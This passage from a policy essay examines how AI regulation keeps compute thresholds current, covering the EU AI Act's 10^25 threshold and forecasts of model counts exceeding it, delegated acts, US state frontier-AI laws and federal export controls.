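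Training compute has practical advantages as a substitute. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets. It also tracks cost, so the duties fall mainly on companies that can afford them.

When EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, only four models in the main public database exceeded the threshold, but by April 2025 about 30 did. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. If the compute used to train frontier models keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, as it has for a decade, it will increase tenfold in about 18 months. A fixed threshold that covers only frontier models today will by then also cover models trained with a tenth of the compute of the largest.

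The number matters more now that the Commission can enforce the rules. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

### How many models will pass it

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed various thresholds by the end of 2028. They first projected the world's total AI compute. Past data suggested it would grow 6.3 times a year, and another analysis suggested 3.4 times. They gave the second figure three times as much weight, for an average of about 4.1 times a year. They then assumed that 40% of this compute would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

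Next they divided the training compute between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90% went into models within a factor of ten of the largest. They also had to guess how much the single largest model would use, and let this vary between 5 and 50% of the year's total. If the largest model takes only 5%, developers can afford many others of similar size. The forecast combines 1,000 runs of the calculation:

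| Threshold (operations) | End of 2024 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 23 (18–27) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10²⁶ | 0 | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10²⁷ | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

Each cell gives the median, with the 90% range in brackets where there is one. Kumar and Manning checked the method by using it to estimate the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell inside the range. This is weaker evidence than a test on new data would be, because they had fitted the method to data that included those years.

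The number of regulated models could also be lower or higher than the forecast. Some of the forecast models will never be on sale in the EU, and the Act may not cover image and video generators. But the database includes only notable models, and a company that modifies someone else's model may have to comply too.

Erben and colleagues think a compute threshold works best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If so, 10²⁵ is already much too low. Raising it to 10²⁶ would bring the median count close to that target now, but the number of models above the threshold would more than triple in the following two years.

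A threshold tied to the frontier would last longer. Kumar and Manning describe a rule that covers any new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest existing model. In their median forecast, the number of new models covered stays at 14 to 16 a year through 2028, although the 90% ranges run from 6 to 35.

### Inference compute and the direction of the change

Counting models by training compute makes sense only if that compute still indicates what a model can do, and Erben and colleagues warn that this link has weakened. Developers now rely more on inference compute and train models on other models' output. Frequent updates also make it hard to tell a new model from a modified old one.

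A model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations falls below the threshold. Most of the later improvements that Davidson and colleagues studied would make it perform at least as well as a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the threshold, but would hardly change its official operation count.

Defenders of the threshold reply that it is only a first filter. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists the number of users and access to tools among the criteria. The law therefore allows for models that the threshold misses, but somebody has to notice them first, which is work the filter was supposed to save.

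The compute threshold has to rise with the frontier if it is meant to identify the most advanced models, but it has to fall if it is meant to identify models that can do a particular kind of harm. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become safer when a rival releases a better one, and developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute. If the compute needed has kept halving every eight months, as it did in the past, matching a model trained with 10²⁵ operations in December 2023 would now take only about 4 × 10²³.

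The Act is closer to the first purpose, since it requires the Commission to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art. But it also allows additional thresholds, so the Commission could raise the compute figure and add a separate test for dangerous abilities.

One of the expert studies written for the Commission, in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes combining scores from several benchmarks, such as MMLU-Pro and HumanEval, and comparing the result with that of a reference model chosen by the regulator. But benchmarks become outdated quickly, so regulators would have to update a whole set of tests instead of a single compute threshold. A lobbying submission in Germany, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, made a similar objection and asked to keep the compute threshold for now, with a capability-based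 alternative beside it.

### How the Commission can change the number

The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a measure it adopts under a power that the European Parliament and the Council (the member states' governments) have given it. Either of them can block the act within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. They can also revoke the power at any time. The power lasts for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless one of them objects.

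Frontier training compute roughly doubles in the six months before a change takes effect, so the Commission would have to base the new threshold on the compute it expects frontier models to use by then.

In July 2025 the Commission was preparing to brief governments on plans for an update (Bertuzzi, 2025). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies, and experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to one by April 2026. The European Union amended many parts of the Act in July 2026 but didn't change Article 51, and the threshold is still 10²⁵.

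A developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the developer has to show this from the model's capabilities. This helps only one company at a time, and officials have to examine each case. As an outdated threshold catches more models, officials have less time for the few at the frontier.

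### Reviews, codes and standards

Article 112 of the Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses need changing. The Commission can change the list of high-risk uses by delegated act, within the areas the Act already names. To add a new ban, Parliament and the Council must amend the Act.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, passed in July 2026, bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the system has adequate safeguards and wasn't built for that purpose. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026, just over a year after the Commission proposed the regulation. Its preamble cites the "deployment and widespread use" of such systems, so lawmakers were responding to harm that had already spread.

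The same regulation shows how a law can fail to address a problem like the one with the invented shop's voice check. It postponed most duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A system whose design stays the same could therefore remain exempt indefinitely, even if someone else's invention makes it unsafe. The main exception is systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030.

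The EU's code of practice also asks companies to estimate when they will reach their next threshold. It should be easier to revise, because the AI Office can invite companies and experts to redraft it without passing a law. In July the EU removed the Commission's option to approve a code through a binding act, partly because codes have limited legal effect. A company that dislikes a new version can decline to sign it and show in another way that it complies with the law.

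Technical standards carry more legal weight, because regulators presume that a company following them complies with the law, but they are very slow to develop. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026. The Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

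### State laws and federal controls in the United States

California's SB 53 sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developer. It has to consider scientific developments, other governments' thresholds and whether a company can tell in advance that the law will apply to it. Only the legislature can change the definitions. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so an outdated compute threshold would do less damage than in the EU.

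New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will publish annual reports. Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly independent audits from 2028, the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit can show that a company's safeguards are outdated, but legislators must still vote to change the law.

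The federal government acted much faster in June 2026. An executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), calls the result a licensing system in practice.

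A company can hardly refuse a voluntary request from a government that has just shown it can act without asking. Outsiders also can't judge whether the June decision was a sensible response to new evidence, because the administration was still refusing in November to release information about the framework.

| Route | Who can change the requirement | Evidence | Time | How to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
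| EU compute threshold | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Progress in algorithms and hardware | Drafting, then 3 to 6 months | EU courts; a developer can also contest its own model's status |
| EU list of bans | Parliament and the Council | The Commission's yearly review | About a year for the 2026 bans | EU courts |
| EU code of practice | The AI Office with those who draft the code | Monitoring by the Commission and member states | No fixed period | Decline to sign |
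| California's definitions | The state legislature | Yearly recommendations from a state department | At least one bill | Courts |
| New York's and Illinois's laws | The state legislatures | Annual reports in New York, audits in Illinois | At least one bill | Courts |
| US export controls | The Commerce Department | Its own judgement of national security, often unpublished | Can be immediate | Very limited court review |

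The quickest route in the table is also the hardest to challenge. Its speed is valuable in an emergency, but a government that uses it for routine updates gives up the public debate in which people would find its mistakes.

### Broad duties, precise thresholds and expiry dates

A law that sets only broad duties could avoid most updating. If the shop had to "take reasonable steps to confirm who is asking for a refund", the duty would not have needed rewriting when voice cloning arrived, because a voice check would have stopped being a reasonable step. The new EU bans work partly like this. They require "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, and the preamble ties adequacy to the state of the art, so the requirement should become stricter as safeguards improve.

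Under a broad duty, nobody knows exactly when the voice check stopped being reasonable, and the shop would probably find out from a court after a theft. A broad duty also favours companies with good lawyers and needs regulators who understand the technology well enough to argue about it. It moves the work of updating from the legislature to inspectors and judges, who may be slower.

A precise threshold lets a company check in minutes whether it has to comply, but the number goes out of date, and a developer can stop training just below it. The AI Act sensibly combines a broad criterion, high-impact capabilities, with a precise number above which a model is presumed to have them. This arrangement depends on somebody keeping the number current, which the EU has so far failed to do.

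Expiry dates are meant to prevent that failure. If a rule lapses unless lawmakers renew it, those who want to keep it have to show that it still works. But a useful rule can also lapse because lawmakers are busy or use the renewal as a bargaining chip. The American terrorism insurance programme, whose disaster scenarios Carpenter and colleagues want to copy for AI, has an end date. Congress has renewed it several times, but let it lapse for nearly two weeks in January 2015.

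Letting the compute threshold expire while keeping the duty it triggers would be safer. For example, a law could replace 10²⁵ with a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run unless the Commission confirmed or changed the figure every two years. If the Commission did not act, the duty would then have a roughly updated threshold instead of none.

### Legal certainty and frequent change

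Companies have good reasons to object to frequent changes. A large training run takes months and costs a great deal, so a developer should know which rules will apply before starting one. A threshold tied to the frontier is especially awkward, because a rival's release could change a company's duties. Regulators also need time to learn a rule before they can apply it consistently.

Much of this uncertainty comes from surprise, which lawmakers could reduce by updating thresholds on a fixed date each year, using a published formula, and applying the old threshold to any training run already under way. Kumar and Manning's example of a frontier-based rule fixes the reference model at the start of each three-month period, so a model released partway through has no effect until the next period. Three months is probably too short for companies planning long training runs, but a yearly figure would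 work the same way.

Leaving a rule alone doesn't guarantee certainty either. Even if the threshold stays at 10²⁵, a developer above it may win an exemption and one below it may be designated anyway. Postponing a rule at the last minute is worse. The EU's delay for high-risk systems became law on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline of 2 August. Companies that had prepared on time had already spent money that those gambling on a delay had saved.

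The case for keeping rules stable is strongest for duties that require expensive equipment or long contracts. It is much weaker for a numerical threshold that determines who must send a notification and run tests, since a developer can adapt to a new threshold within weeks.

### Where foresight has changed a rule

The clearest examples of foresight changing requirements come from outside AI. Monitoring under London's flood plan brought the deadline for raising some defences forward by 15 years. Warnings that quantum computers could break existing encryption led to new standards before anyone had built a machine capable of doing so.

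The documented links between foresight and rule changes are weaker in AI. The European Commission's *New JRC collection of external scientific reports* (2025) states that the work of its expert pool informed the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models. The experts did look ahead, and Erben and colleagues discussed inference compute and recommended regular reviews of the compute threshold. But the guidelines only interpret the law, and the threshold did not change. In California, the governor's office linked SB 53 to a report by a panel of AI experts. That report relied largely on history, including how tobacco and energy companies had handled evidence of harm, and did not test the law against scenarios.

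No official document credits Kumar and Manning's forecast with changing a threshold, although it gave the Commission more than a year's notice before enforcement began. GO-Science's account of how the health department used its scenarios doesn't name a policy that changed either. The EU introduced its new bans after widespread abuse and postponed the high-risk rules after missed deadlines for standards.

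Foresight may have had more influence than we can tell from these records, since officials rarely write down which scenario or forecast changed their minds. Governments could easily fix this by stating the evidence behind each revision, including any forecast, and the date by which they expect to need another. California could start with its first yearly recommendations, due by 1 January 2027.
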